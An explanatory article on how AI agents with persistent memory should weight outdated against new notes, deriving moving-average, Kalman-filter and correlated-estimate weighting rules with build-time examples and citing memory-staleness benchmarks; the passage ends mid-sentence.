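# How AI agents with persistent memory should weight old and new information when facts change

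## How stored notes become outdated

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or code editor. The model retains nothing between sessions, and each session begins with an empty context window, the text the model can consider at once. Developers therefore give agents a persistent memory, usually files or a database, where the agents leave notes for later sessions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, users of the programming agent Claude Code write some standing instructions themselves, and the model adds its own notes based on their corrections and preferences.

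People change jobs, programs get slower, and trips end, but an agent's notes about them stay the same. When newer evidence arrives, or enough time passes, the agent has to decide how much weight to give the old note. Statisticians faced a numerical version of this problem long before AI agents existed, when they had to decide how much weight last month's measurement should get in an estimate of today's value. The problem is harder for agents in one respect, because most of their notes are sentences rather than numbers.

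### From conversation to answer

A note goes through four steps in which the agent writes it, the memory stores it, a search retrieves it, and a language model reads it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same steps to find out where agents go wrong after weeks of use. Writing condenses a conversation and usually loses detail. Retrieval selects the notes that seem relevant to the current request, most often by comparing their wording with that of the request. (Some systems skip this step and put the whole memory in front of the model every time.) The language model that receives the notes in its prompt, called the reader model, then acts on them. Surveys divide the process slightly differently. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) puts conflict resolution, forgetting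 and decay over time under "management", which in the four-step scheme means maintaining the stored notes.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, includes an everyday example of a note becoming outdated. A user on a trip tells ChatGPT that they are in Singapore and want a dinner recommendation, and the assistant correctly records the location. The note stays in the store after the trip ends. Later, back home in California, the user asks for take-out that is still open tonight. The system retrieves the location note because the answer depends on where the user is. The reader model then calculates that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends places there that are open around the clock, so the outdated note makes both the city and the time wrong.

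The error arose outside the system, when the user boarded a plane and told nobody. It is hard to point to a step that failed, because the note was accurate when it was written, the store preserved it, the search found something relevant, and the model used what it got. Cases like this are common enough that OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around them. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the older saved memories "often became stale and relied on users to manually manage updates". Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's own tests of requests where the passing of time changes the right answer, accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the new system, which still leaves about one in four answers wrong.

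A stale note was correct when the agent wrote it but no longer matches the world. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) defines staleness as a relation between a note's content and the current record, so a note can become stale even though its link to its original source remains correct. In the paper's experiment, an agent inherits a note based on a record from day 31 and must make a decision on day 79. A newer record replaces the original on day 68 in one version of the experiment but not in the other. The note is identical in both versions, so the agent can't tell from the text alone whether it is stale. The agent needs other information, such as a date combined with an estimate of how long facts of that kind last, or a fresh look at the source.

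An agent can retrieve an outdated note even when its memory also holds the newer version. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan, who rode for the team Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. If the question is which team Sagan rides for now, both notes match it about equally well in a similarity search, because both name Sagan and the question names neither team. On a test set of 468 real facts of this kind, a standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, which is about what random selection would give with roughly two stored versions per fact.

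### What the agent knows and what it is trying to know

In tracking theory, the state is the true current value of what the agent tracks, such as where the user lives or how long a software build takes this week (a build turns source code into a working program). The agent cannot see the state directly. It gets observations, which are pieces of evidence about the state at a given time, usually with some error. It combines these with its earlier guesses to form an estimate, its best guess of the state. A note is any item in persistent memory, and it may contain an observation or an estimate. "The build on 3 March took 14 minutes" is an observation, while "Builds take about 12 minutes" is an estimate. Someone who later reads that estimate cannot tell how many builds it was based on or when they ran.

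*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant's memory in these same terms, except that it uses "belief" for "estimate". The user's circumstances, such as health, location and daily routine, form a hidden state, and each message is partial and noisy evidence about a few of them. In one example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions the electricity and water for a flat in Portland. The second message is an observation from which a careful reader infers that the state has changed, even though the user never says they have moved. Language models often miss inferences of this type.

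The state a note describes can drift, changing gradually in many small steps, or jump suddenly to a new value. An agent should therefore distinguish between facts that stay the same, facts that drift, and facts that jump.

A project's typical build time changes gradually. Each week's work adds or removes a few seconds, so last month's figure is slightly off but still useful. A person's employer changes all at once, so a note about it can be correct for years and then become completely wrong in a day. The facts in Murshed's collection, which include sports teams, employers and heads of government, behave this way, with an average of 2.1 different values each from 2010 to 2020. A birthplace hardly ever changes, so if a new note contradicts an old one about where somebody was born, one of the two was probably wrong from the start.

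The boundaries are not strict, since a build time that has drifted for a year will jump on the day the team buys a faster server. An agent also can't infer from the shape of a change how often to expect one, and several groups have sorted facts by duration instead. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) sorts questions by whether their answers never change, last several years, or last a year or less. In the synthetic user histories of *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026), 26% of the facts are stable ones such as a profession, valid for anything from 90 days to ten years, and 20% are facts that get revised, such as the user's current project. The largest group, 42%, is short-lived observations that keep recurring with the same value. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) sorts facts into eleven categories and gives each a half-life, the time after which a note's weight has halved. Obligations have a half-life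 of five days, but a deadline becomes more relevant as it approaches, so the note about it should gain weight before it loses any.

### Why more history can make an estimate worse

When a quantity drifts over time, there is an exact answer to how much an old note about it should count. An agent with several past measurements can combine them in a weighted average by multiplying each value by a weight and adding the results, with weights that add up to one. In a plain average, all the weights are equal. In an example from NIST's *What are Moving Average or Smoothing Techniques?*, the values 3, 4 and 5 each have a weight of one third, and their average is 4.

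Equal weights work well when the quantity being measured stays constant, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel and every additional measurement helps. They work poorly when the quantity changes. For example, a NIST table shows a computer maker's yearly income rising from about 46 million dollars in 1985 to about 51 million in 1994. The ten-year mean is 48.7 million, which is 2.1 million below the latest year's income. A forecast for 1995 would be more accurate if it left out the figures from the 1980s.

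In *Optimal Moving Average Estimation of Noisy Random Walks*, Haeri, Soleimani and Jerath work out how much history is too much for a simple model of drift. Between observations, the state takes a random step up or down with variance Q (variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here zero). Each observation equals the state plus a random error with variance R. The agent estimates the current state by averaging the last n observations with equal weights.

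The newest observation reflects every step the state has taken. The one before it lacks the latest step, the one before that lacks the latest two, and so on back through the window. The latest step is therefore absent from n − 1 of the n observations, and the average picks up only 1/n of it. Squaring the missing share of each step and adding them up gives the part of the error that comes from drift. The measurement errors, being independent, partly cancel and leave R/n. Together:

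$$\text{error variance} = Q\,\frac{2n^2 - 3n + 1}{6n} + \frac{R}{n} \approx \frac{Qn}{3} + \frac{R}{n}$$

The first term grows with n and the second shrinks. Suppose that the typical build time moves by about 19 seconds from one build to the next, and that a single build misses the typical time by about a minute. In minutes, that makes Q = 0.1 and R = 1, and the exact formula gives these error variances:

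| Observations averaged (n) | Part from drift | Part from measurement error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.01 | 3.29 |

The approximation on the right of the formula is slightly high, giving 0.37 for n = 6 and 1.03 for n = 30. Averaging six observations gives the best estimate. Averaging thirty is hardly better than using the newest one alone, and averaging more than thirty is worse. If an agent averaged its last hundred builds, its estimate would have three times the error variance of one based only on the latest log.

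The best window length n is a whole number next to $\sqrt{3R/Q + 1/2}$, which is 5.5 in this example. Noisier measurements (larger R) call for a longer window, and faster drift (larger Q) calls for a shorter one. An agent that does not know Q and R can still find the window from its past measurements, without observing the state. Haeri and colleagues prove that the same n minimises the Allan variance, which is half the average squared difference between the means of two neighbouring windows. This method needs a fair amount of history and relies on the drift having the form the model assumes.

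Averaging over a window also makes the estimate lag behind the true value. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) puts the delay at about half the window's length. In its simulated economy, where the quantity being estimated changes over time, a window of 40 periods gives an erratic estimate, one of 160 gives a smooth estimate that lags far behind, and one of 80 is the least bad. Weights that shrink gradually with age do somewhat better than a hard cut-off after n observations, provided that the newest observation gets the right weight.

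A plain average handles sudden jumps worse than gradual drift. If a new server cuts the build time from 12 minutes to 4, an agent that averages its last 30 builds will still estimate 10.4 minutes after six builds on the new server. An agent can't average two employers, but it can make the same mistake with written notes if it counts how many support each value. This gives every note equal weight, so ten old mentions of the previous employer will outweigh one mention of the new one.

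### Two opposite errors

Every decision about old information trades off two errors, which correspond to the two middle columns of the table. An agent can keep old information too long, so that its estimate lags behind the current state, or it can discard information that is still good. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) splits the error in the same way when estimating a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The error from using the latest r samples is at most a statistical error, which comes from having few samples, plus a drift error, which comes from including samples from before the situation changed.

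When an agent stores notes as sentences, it may have only one note of a fact, so wrongly discarding that note often means losing the fact entirely. Stable facts are most at risk because they typically come up only once in the histories of *Some Memories Must Fade*. A rule that drops whatever the user has not repeated lately would therefore delete the user's profession but keep a recently repeated breakfast order.

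Zhu and colleagues measured how often ten memory systems lost stored facts and how often they answered with outdated values over 50 sessions. With gpt-6-luna as the language model in each, MemoryOS had lost none of the stored facts by the end, but it gave an outdated value for 85% of the attributes that had changed. A system they call Consolidating, which keeps rewriting its memory to fit a fixed size limit, gave an outdated value for only 4% of the changed attributes but had lost 97% of the facts it was supposed to retain.

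An agent does not have to settle for a compromise between those extremes. SimpleMem, in which the language model turns the dialogue into compact notes, also lost none of its facts in that test and gave outdated values for only 9% of the changed attributes. When an older, weaker model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote the notes, that figure rose to 43%. A rule that treats all notes alike, such as a fixed window or a single rate of forgetting, can only reduce one of these errors by increasing the other. The difference between the two models suggests that an agent reduces both when it can tell which of its notes the new information affects.

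## Weighting repeated measurements of a drifting quantity

An agent that lets the weights shrink gradually with age, instead of cutting them off at the end of a window, has to keep only one running estimate. Each time a new observation arrives, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \text{gain} \times (\text{observation} - \text{old estimate})$$

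The gain is the share of weight given to the newest observation. If the agent's notes list a typical build time of 12 minutes and today's build took 14, a gain of 0.27 moves the estimate to about 12.5. A gain of 1 would replace the estimate with 14, ignoring all earlier builds, and a gain of 0 would leave it at 12 no matter what the agent observed. The best value in between depends on how fast the quantity drifts and how noisy the observations are.

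### Deriving the best gain

The derivation uses the same model as the window formula, with drift variance Q between observations and measurement error variance R. Statisticians call it the random-walk-plus-noise model, or the local level model.

Let V be the error variance of the estimate just after the last update. The state has taken another step since then, so as a guess about the current state the old estimate now has the error variance P = V + Q. The new observation has the error variance R. Its error has nothing to do with the errors of earlier observations, so the two sources of error simply add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight. With a gain of K, the new estimate has the error variance

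$$(1-K)^2 P + K^2 R$$

This expression is smallest when

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

The less reliable the old estimate is compared with the new observation, the more weight the new observation should get. Substituting this K into the expression gives an error variance of K × R. The gain therefore also measures the estimate's accuracy. At a gain of 0.27, the estimate has 27% of the error variance of a single measurement.

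This rule is the one-dimensional case of the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for tracking a hidden state through noisy observations. Engineers call K the Kalman gain. If the steps and errors follow a normal distribution, no other rule has a smaller average squared error. If they do not, the rule is still the best among those that add up past observations with fixed weights, but a non-linear rule may beat it. For example, if a network failure makes one build take 40 minutes, a gain of 0.27 raises the estimate from 12 minutes to almost 20, and the estimate takes several ordinary builds to come back down. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) derives a variant that is robust to such outliers.

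The best gain falls as the agent learns. An agent with no earlier knowledge must adopt its first observation as its estimate, so its first gain is 1. In the example with Q = 0.1 and R = 1, the following gains are 0.52, 0.38, 0.33 and 0.30. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (Donker van Heel and Shephard, 2025) gives the general recursion, which includes the plain average as a special case. Without drift, the gains are those of a plain average, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and they shrink towards zero because an estimate of a constant keeps getting better. When the state drifts, the agent loses some information at every step, so the gain stops falling once each new observation adds as much information as the drift removes.

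That point is easy to find. In the steady state the error variance is KR after every update, so P = KR + Q. Dividing by R, writing q for the ratio Q/R and inserting the result into the formula for K gives K² + qK − q = 0, and therefore

$$K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

The gain depends only on the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. An agent that switches its units from minutes to seconds multiplies both variances by 3,600 and gets the same gain.

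### How fast old observations lose weight

The old estimate already contains the previous observation with weight K, and the update multiplies that by 1 − K. The observation before it has gone through two such reductions. Written out in full, the estimate is

$$K y_t + K(1-K)\,y_{t-1} + K(1-K)^2\,y_{t-2} + \dots$$

where $y_t$ is the newest observation. With a gain of 0.27, the weights are 0.27, 0.20, 0.14, 0.11 and so on. Each is 73% of the one before, and this percentage is the discount factor. The half-life of an observation is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − K) updates. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) proves the same equivalence in continuous time: a steady Kalman filter with observations spaced Δt apart is an exponential average with the time constant −Δt/ln(1 − K), and multiplying that by 0.69 gives the half-life.

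Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, also reports how long it takes for an observation's weight to fall to a tenth, and calls this its life span. For three ratios of drift to noise, the formulas give:

| q = Q/R | Gain | Discount factor | Half-life (updates) | Life span (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6.9 | 23 |

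The half-life is close to 0.69 divided by the square root of q in all three rows, so if the variance of the drift is a hundredth as large, old observations should keep their weight ten times as long.

For q = 0.1, the best window in the build-time example was six builds long, with an error variance of 0.32. The exponential average reduces this to 0.27 by giving more of the weight to recent builds. It uses about the same amount of evidence as the window. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (Movellan, 2015) defines the effective number of observations in an exponential average as (1 + discount factor)/(1 − discount factor), which is 6.4 here.

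### Muth's result

People used exponential averages long before they knew when the method was optimal. According to *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005), Robert Brown developed it for the US Navy during the Second World War to track submarines with a mechanical computing device. The Navy later adopted it to forecast demand for spare parts because it needed less data storage than moving averages. In the 1950s the economist Milton Friedman proposed that people forecast their income with an exponential average of their past income, on the informal grounds that this seemed plausible.

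In 1960 Muth turned the question around and looked for the kind of quantity for which Friedman's formula would be the best possible forecast. The answer was a series with two random components, one that lasts for a single period and one that lasts through all later periods. A bonus raises this month's income only, while a promotion raises every month's income from now on. The lasting component is a random walk and the passing one is noise, so this is the random-walk-plus-noise model. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* reproduces the result with a Kalman filter. When the lasting shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and the passing ones a standard deviation of 5, q is 0.04 and the gain 0.18. (The mathematics is older still. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, shows that Wold's doctoral thesis of 1938 already contained it as a special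 case.)

Muth's argument also shows that an agent using a fixed discount factor is making an assumption about how the quantity changes. *Conditions for the optimality of exponential smoothing forecast procedures* (1978) proves that Brown's family of methods gives the smallest squared errors only for a limited class of processes. An agent that uses the simple exponential average, for example, tacitly assumes that the best forecast for next week is also the best forecast for next year. That seems reasonable for a build time that drifts as the code base changes, but it is wrong for a quantity that tends to return to a normal level, which needs a different rule.

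### What a wrong gain costs

An agent will rarely know Q and R exactly, so it matters how much it loses with the wrong gain. An update with a fixed gain a turns the error variance V into (1 − a)²(V + Q) + a²R. In the long run V no longer changes from one update to the next, and solving for it gives

$$V = \frac{(1-a)^2 Q + a^2 R}{1-(1-a)^2}$$

With Q = 0.1 and R = 1 as before:

| Gain used | Error variance |
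|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.27 (best) | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

The curve is quite flat around its minimum. If the agent's guess of q is off by a factor of two in either direction, the error variance rises by only about 7%. If the guess is off by a factor of ten, the agent uses a gain of roughly 0.10 or 0.62, and the error variance rises by more than 70%. An agent that keeps its notes in sentences and can only guess at the numbers can therefore get most of the benefit from a rough idea of how quickly something drifts.

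Setting the gain far too low is worse than setting it far too high. Too high a gain can't push the error variance above R, because the worst the agent can do is rely on the latest measurement alone. When the gain is too low, the error variance is close to Q/(2a), which grows without limit as the gain approaches zero. At a gain of 0.02 it is already 2.4. A high gain is still not a safe default for quantities that hardly drift. At q = 0.01, an agent that uses only its newest observation has more than ten times the error variance it would have with the best gain.

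### Observations at uneven intervals

Agents don't take measurements on a schedule. A user may open a project every week in spring and then not again until autumn. A random walk takes more steps in a longer gap, and its variance grows in proportion to the elapsed time. *Continuous-time state-space methods for delta-O-18 and delta-C-13* (2024), on time series of oxygen and carbon isotopes, accordingly multiplies the drift variance by the length of each interval. After a gap of τ weeks, with Q now meaning the drift variance per week, the best gain is

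$$K = \frac{V + Q\tau}{V + Q\tau + R}$$

Suppose the agent in the example has logged one build a week for a long time, so V = 0.27. If the next log comes after one week, V + Qτ is 0.37 and the gain is 0.27. If it comes after ten weeks, V + Qτ is 1.27 and the gain is 0.56. After that update, the estimate's error variance is 0.56 instead of the usual 0.27, so the next three weekly builds also get higher gains of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.30 before the gain settles near 0.27 again.

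A simple way to handle gaps is to shrink every old weight by a fixed percentage per week. Movellan's smoother does this, and Gardner describes an earlier version by Wright that gives missing observations zero weight and discounts the rest by age. At equal intervals this method is identical to the steady Kalman filter. At uneven intervals both reduce the weight of the old estimate after a long gap, but by different amounts, as Movellan notes. In the Kalman filter the old estimate's weight is R/(V + Qτ + R), which falls much more slowly than an exponential curve. It is 73% after one week, 44% after ten weeks and 15% after a year.

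For short gaps the difference hardly matters. After two weeks, the Kalman gain is 0.32, and weekly discounting at 73% gives the new build a weight of 0.34. After ten weeks, discounting by age gives the new build a weight of 0.86, and the updated estimate has an error variance of 0.77, when the lowest possible is 0.56. An agent that ignored the gap and kept using a weight of 0.27 would do about as well, with an error variance of 0.75. Discounting by age gives the new build too much weight because a ten-week-old estimate based on many builds can still be nearly as good as a single noisy build from today. Gardner reports a comparison by Aldrin and Damsleth in which optimal weights did no better than Wright's simple procedure, but they tested only two series. The difference is more likely to matter for agents that return to a project after months.

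According to Gardner's review, when a single report combines the data of k periods, such as one total for a whole quarter, the gain should rise to 1 − (1 − a)^k. The gain is higher because such a report contains more evidence than a single measurement. This formula is easy to misapply to a build log that arrives after k weeks without one. That log is still only one measurement, so the formula would give it too much weight.

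If no new observation arrives, the best estimate of a random walk stays the same while its uncertainty grows. In the example, the standard deviation of the error rises from about half a minute to more than one minute over ten weeks. A Kalman filter computes this standard deviation as it runs, which Movellan counts as its advantage over plain exponential smoothing. An agent that records it next to the estimate can later tell whether the estimate is still accurate enough for the decision it faces.

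### Quantities that return to an average

Some quantities fluctuate around a stable level. Take the waiting time for a shared test machine, which is 10 minutes on average but was 30 minutes last week because of a release. If half of any deviation usually disappears within a week, the best guess for this week is 20 minutes, for next week 15, and for a date ten weeks away just over 10. In general, with long-run average m and a fraction φ of the deviation surviving each week, the old estimate should become

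$$m + \varphi^{\tau} \times (\text{old estimate} - m)$$

after τ weeks, before the agent combines it with any new observation. For a random walk φ is 1 and nothing shrinks. Here the old estimate loses influence even when no newer evidence exists, and its weight goes to the long-run average.

*Bayesian information engine that optimally exploits noisy measurements* (2022) derives the corresponding Kalman filter for a position that is pulled back towards a resting point. Its update weights the old estimate by $e^{-t}$ and the resting point by 1 − $e^{-t}$, where t is the time between measurements in suitable units. Donker van Heel and Shephard build the long-run average into the exponential average. In one of their settings, each new estimate consists of 93% of the previous estimate, 4.9% of the new observation and 2.1% of the long-run average. The 2.1% weight is enough to stop the estimate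 from drifting away.

Over a long gap, the error variance of a random walk grows without limit and the gain approaches 1. For a quantity that returns to its average, the error variance levels off at S, the quantity's ordinary variance around that average, so the gain never exceeds S/(S + R), where R is the variance of a single measurement. If S for the waiting time is four times R, even an agent returning after a year should give its first new measurement a weight of no more than 0.8.

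Old observations of such quantities therefore also help an agent estimate the long-run average. A waiting time recorded in March contains almost no information about how today differs from a normal day, but it still helps establish what a normal day is. An agent that deletes the record because its weight in the running estimate has fallen to zero worsens its estimate of the long-run average.

### Estimating drift and noise from the record

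An agent can estimate Q and R from how consecutive observations differ. The difference between two neighbouring observations consists of one step of the state, plus the newer measurement error, minus the older one. Its variance is therefore Q + 2R. Two neighbouring differences have one measurement error in common, which counts positively in the earlier difference and negatively in the later one. An unusually slow build produces a rise followed by a fall. This makes the covariance between neighbouring differences (the average of their products) equal to −R, and so

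$$R = -\text{covariance}, \qquad Q = \text{variance} + 2 \times \text{covariance}$$

Suppose eleven weekly builds took 12, 14, 13, 12, 14, 14, 12, 13, 14, 12 and 14 minutes. The differences between consecutive builds are 2, −1, −1, 2, 0, −2, 1, 1, −2 and 2. Their squares average 2.4, and the nine products of neighbouring differences average −1.11. This gives R = 1.11 and Q = 2.4 − 2.22 = 0.18. The ratio q = Q/R is 0.16, and the best gain is 0.33.

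The correlation between neighbouring differences provides a check on the model. It is the covariance divided by the variance, here −0.46. *Bollinger Bands Thirty Years Later* (2012) shows that a random walk with noise always has a correlation between −0.5 and 0. A clearly positive value in a long record means rises tend to follow rises, as when a growing test suite makes every build a little slower than the last. A simple exponential average would then always lag behind.

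Eleven builds are far too few to estimate Q reliably, though. If a twelfth build takes 15 minutes, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.59 and a half-life of less than one build. If it takes 13 minutes instead, the estimate of Q is negative, which is impossible for a variance, so the agent would have to conclude that the build time doesn't drift and weight all the builds equally.

*Optimal estimates of diffusion coefficients from molecular dynamics simulations* (2020) applies the same estimator to moving molecules and gives a formula for its variance. For a true Q of 0.1 and an R of 1, the standard deviation of the estimate of Q is about 0.70 with 20 differences and 0.30 with 100. Reducing it to 0.1, equal to Q, takes almost 900 differences, or 17 years of weekly builds. The estimator is only guaranteed to be close to optimal when the drift is large compared with the noise, and in this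 example it is small.

Drift is easier to distinguish from measurement error over longer intervals. Two builds ten weeks apart differ by ten steps of drift but still only two measurement errors, so drift accounts for a third of the variance in their difference (1 out of 3), compared with a twentieth (0.1 out of 2.1) for builds one week apart. *Real-time single-molecule 3D tracking in E. coli based on cross-entropy minimization* uses longer lags for this reason when noise is much larger than a molecule's single steps.

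An agent can also choose the gain directly, without estimating Q and R. For each of a range of gains, it predicts every observation in its record from the earlier ones and adds up the squared prediction errors. It then keeps the gain with the smallest total. Gardner cites a proof by Gijbels and colleagues that this is equivalent to cross-validation, which means fitting a model on one part of the data and testing it on another. When the errors are normally distributed, a closely related calculation gives the likelihood of the whole record for any Q and R. Shephard writes this likelihood in terms of the same one-step prediction errors.

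This makes much better use of the data. In long records, the standard error of a gain chosen this way is about √((1 − (1 − K)²)/n) for n observations. With 100 builds and a true gain of 0.27, it is 0.07, and using any gain between 0.20 and 0.34 increases the agent's error very little. Short records remain a problem because the agent can only compare its predictions with noisy observations. A gain of 0.10 raises the error variance of the estimate from 0.27 to 0.48, but it raises the variance of the prediction error only from 1.37 to 1.58, because the prediction error also includes the next step and the next measurement error. For the eleven builds above, starting from the first build, a fixed gain of about 0.25 has the smallest mean squared prediction error, at 1.35. A plain running average of all earlier builds does better, at 1.22. The record is too short to show that the build time drifts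 at all, although the calculation from differences gave an estimated gain of 0.33.

Ecologists have run into the same difficulty with more complicated models. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, simulated series of 100 observations in which the state kept 70% of its deviation from the average at each step. They estimated the states in each series twice, once with parameters fitted to that series and once with the true parameters. In 29.6% of the simulations, the typical error was at least 50% larger with the fitted parameters. The results were worst when measurement noise exceeded drift, which is when an agent most needs a filter. The fit often put the measurement noise close to zero, so the estimated state followed every observation. Using series of 500 observations reduced the problem but did not remove it. The problem was also milder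 for a pure random walk, which has one fewer parameter to estimate.

Knowing the measurement noise in advance helped most in their simulations, cutting the share of bad fits from 29.6% to 5.0%. *Pointwise error estimates in localization microscopy* recommends using an independent value for the noise when one is available, because the variance of the differences alone then gives a better estimate of the drift. A software agent can measure the noise by running the same build twice in a row, whereas ecologists often can't measure an animal's position twice at the same moment. The state has no time to drift between the two runs, so half the average squared difference between paired runs estimates R directly.

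Auger-Méthé and colleagues also suggest sharing parameters between similar cases. They fitted a separate noise level for each of 15 polar bears, and the estimate was near zero for three of them, although they lived on much the same sea ice as the others. Fitting a single noise level would have used the data from all 15 bears. Similarly, an agent with four logs from a new project can start with the drift and noise it measured in older projects, then adjust them as it collects more logs.

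The drift rate can change, for instance when a team starts rewriting its build system. Shephard lets q vary over time by running a thousand or more Kalman filters in parallel, each with its own history of q, and giving more weight to those that predict the data well. When q rises, the discount factor falls, and old observations lose their influence faster until q falls again. Shephard developed this method to forecast quarterly US inflation, for which decades of data are available. With a few dozen observations, an agent can hardly estimate a constant drift rate, let alone track a changing one.

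## Combining notes that already contain older information

The Kalman gain is the weight an agent should give a new measurement whose error is independent of the errors in earlier ones. Many notes in an agent's memory don't meet this condition because they are derived notes, which the agent wrote from earlier notes. Summaries, running estimates and merged notes are all derived notes, and they contain old evidence in proportions the agent often didn't record.

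Weighting derived notes by date goes wrong for two reasons. First, the date shows when a note was written, but the evidence behind it is older. In the build-time example with a gain of 0.27, the running estimate the agent saves today rests on builds that are 2.7 weeks old on average. Second, the notes overlap. Last week's running estimate makes up 73% of this week's, so an agent that averages the two counts every earlier build twice, which gives last week's build a weight of 0.23 and today's only 0.14.

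Counting old evidence twice makes the estimate only slightly worse, raising its error variance from 0.27 to 0.30, but it makes the agent too confident in that estimate. If the agent treats the two notes as independent and weights each by the inverse of its error variance, it will calculate a combined error variance of 0.16, when the real one is 0.29. At the next update it will then use a gain of 0.20 when its real error calls for 0.28, so it will react too slowly to new evidence.

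### The weighting rule for correlated errors

The errors of two notes are correlated if the notes tend to be wrong in the same direction. Notes that share old builds have this property, because both will be too low if builds have since become slower. For any set of notes, the agent can arrange the error variances and covariances in a matrix C, with the variances on the diagonal. If no note is systematically too high or too low, and the weights w add up to one, the combined estimate has the error variance wᵀCw. The weights that make it smallest are

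$$w = \frac{C^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^\top C^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. Physicists call the result the best linear unbiased estimate, a technique that Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, date to the 1930s. With these weights, every note's error has the same covariance with the combined error. If one note had a higher covariance than another, the agent could improve the estimate by moving some weight between them. When all the errors are independent, the rule weights each note by the inverse of its variance, and for an old estimate and a new measurement this gives the Kalman gain.

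For two notes with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance c, the weight of the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - c}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2c}$$

Suppose one note gives a build time of 12 minutes with an error variance of 1, and a less accurate note gives 15 minutes with an error variance of 2. The best way to combine them depends heavily on the covariance:

| Covariance | Weight of the 12-minute note | Weight of the 15-minute note | Combined estimate | Error variance | Error variance if the agent assumes independence |
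|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 12.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 12.0 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 11.0 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| 1.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 9.75 | 0.78 | 1.24 |

With a covariance of 1.2, the less accurate note gets a negative weight, and the best estimate is 11 minutes, lower than both notes. An agent that assumed the notes were independent would estimate 13 minutes and do worse than if it had ignored the 15-minute note.

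Estimating 11 minutes from notes of 12 and 15 can be right, even though 11 is lower than both. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains why. When two forecasts share most of their error, both are probably too high or both too low, and the less accurate one is probably further off. The gap between them then indicates the direction and size of the shared error. Here both notes are probably too high, the 15-minute note by more, so the true value is probably below 12.

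The weight of the less accurate note becomes negative once the covariance exceeds the smaller of the two variances, which is 1 in this example. If the covariance equals the smaller variance, the weight is zero. Radchenko and colleagues point out that this happens when one forecast is a copy of the other with extra noise. It also happens with successive running estimates. Last week's running estimate has an error variance of 0.37 when used to estimate today's build time, and its error covariance with today's estimate is 0.27, the same as today's own error variance. The old estimate therefore gets zero weight, so an agent that has updated with the right gain should overwrite it instead of averaging it with the new one.

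### Learning from other people's estimates

When several people or agents each mix the same old information with their own new evidence, the covariance can be high enough for negative weights. *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023) analyses this situation for people who learn partly from one another, such as graduates trying to find out what jobs in their field currently pay.

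In each period, the state becomes a fixed fraction of its previous value plus a random step with a variance of 1. If the fraction is 1, the state follows a random walk. Each person then receives a private signal equal to the state plus an independent error, and some people's signals may be more precise than others'. Everyone also sees their network neighbours' estimates from the previous period, but not the signals behind them. They combine this information using the weighting rule above.

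The neighbours' estimates all date from the previous period, so they miss the latest step. This adds 1 to every variance and covariance among them. Each person therefore puts more weight on their own signal and less on the neighbours as a group, but the neighbours' weights relative to each other stay the same.

The weights people use now determine how correlated their estimates will be in the next period, and those correlations determine the next weights. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that this process has an equilibrium, in which everyone can keep using the same weights indefinitely. To find their own weights, a person needs only the error variances and covariances of their neighbours' estimates, which they can work out from a record of past errors.

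Their example of a source, the media and the public shows where negative weights come from. The source knows the state exactly and announces it. Media outlets hear each announcement one period late and combine it with their own signals about the current state. The public sees only the outlets' reports. If the outlets' signals are equally precise, each outlet gives its own signal the same weight. Averaging many reports then cancels the outlets' individual errors but leaves a fixed mixture of the new state and the old one, however many outlets someone follows.

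Now suppose that the outlets in group A have precise signals and report 0.8 times the new state plus 0.2 times the old one, while those in group B have poorer signals and report 0.4 times the new state plus 0.6 times the old one. If the state has risen from 10 to 15, group A reports 14 and group B reports 12 on average. The plain average of 13 is too low because it still contains 40% of the old state. But

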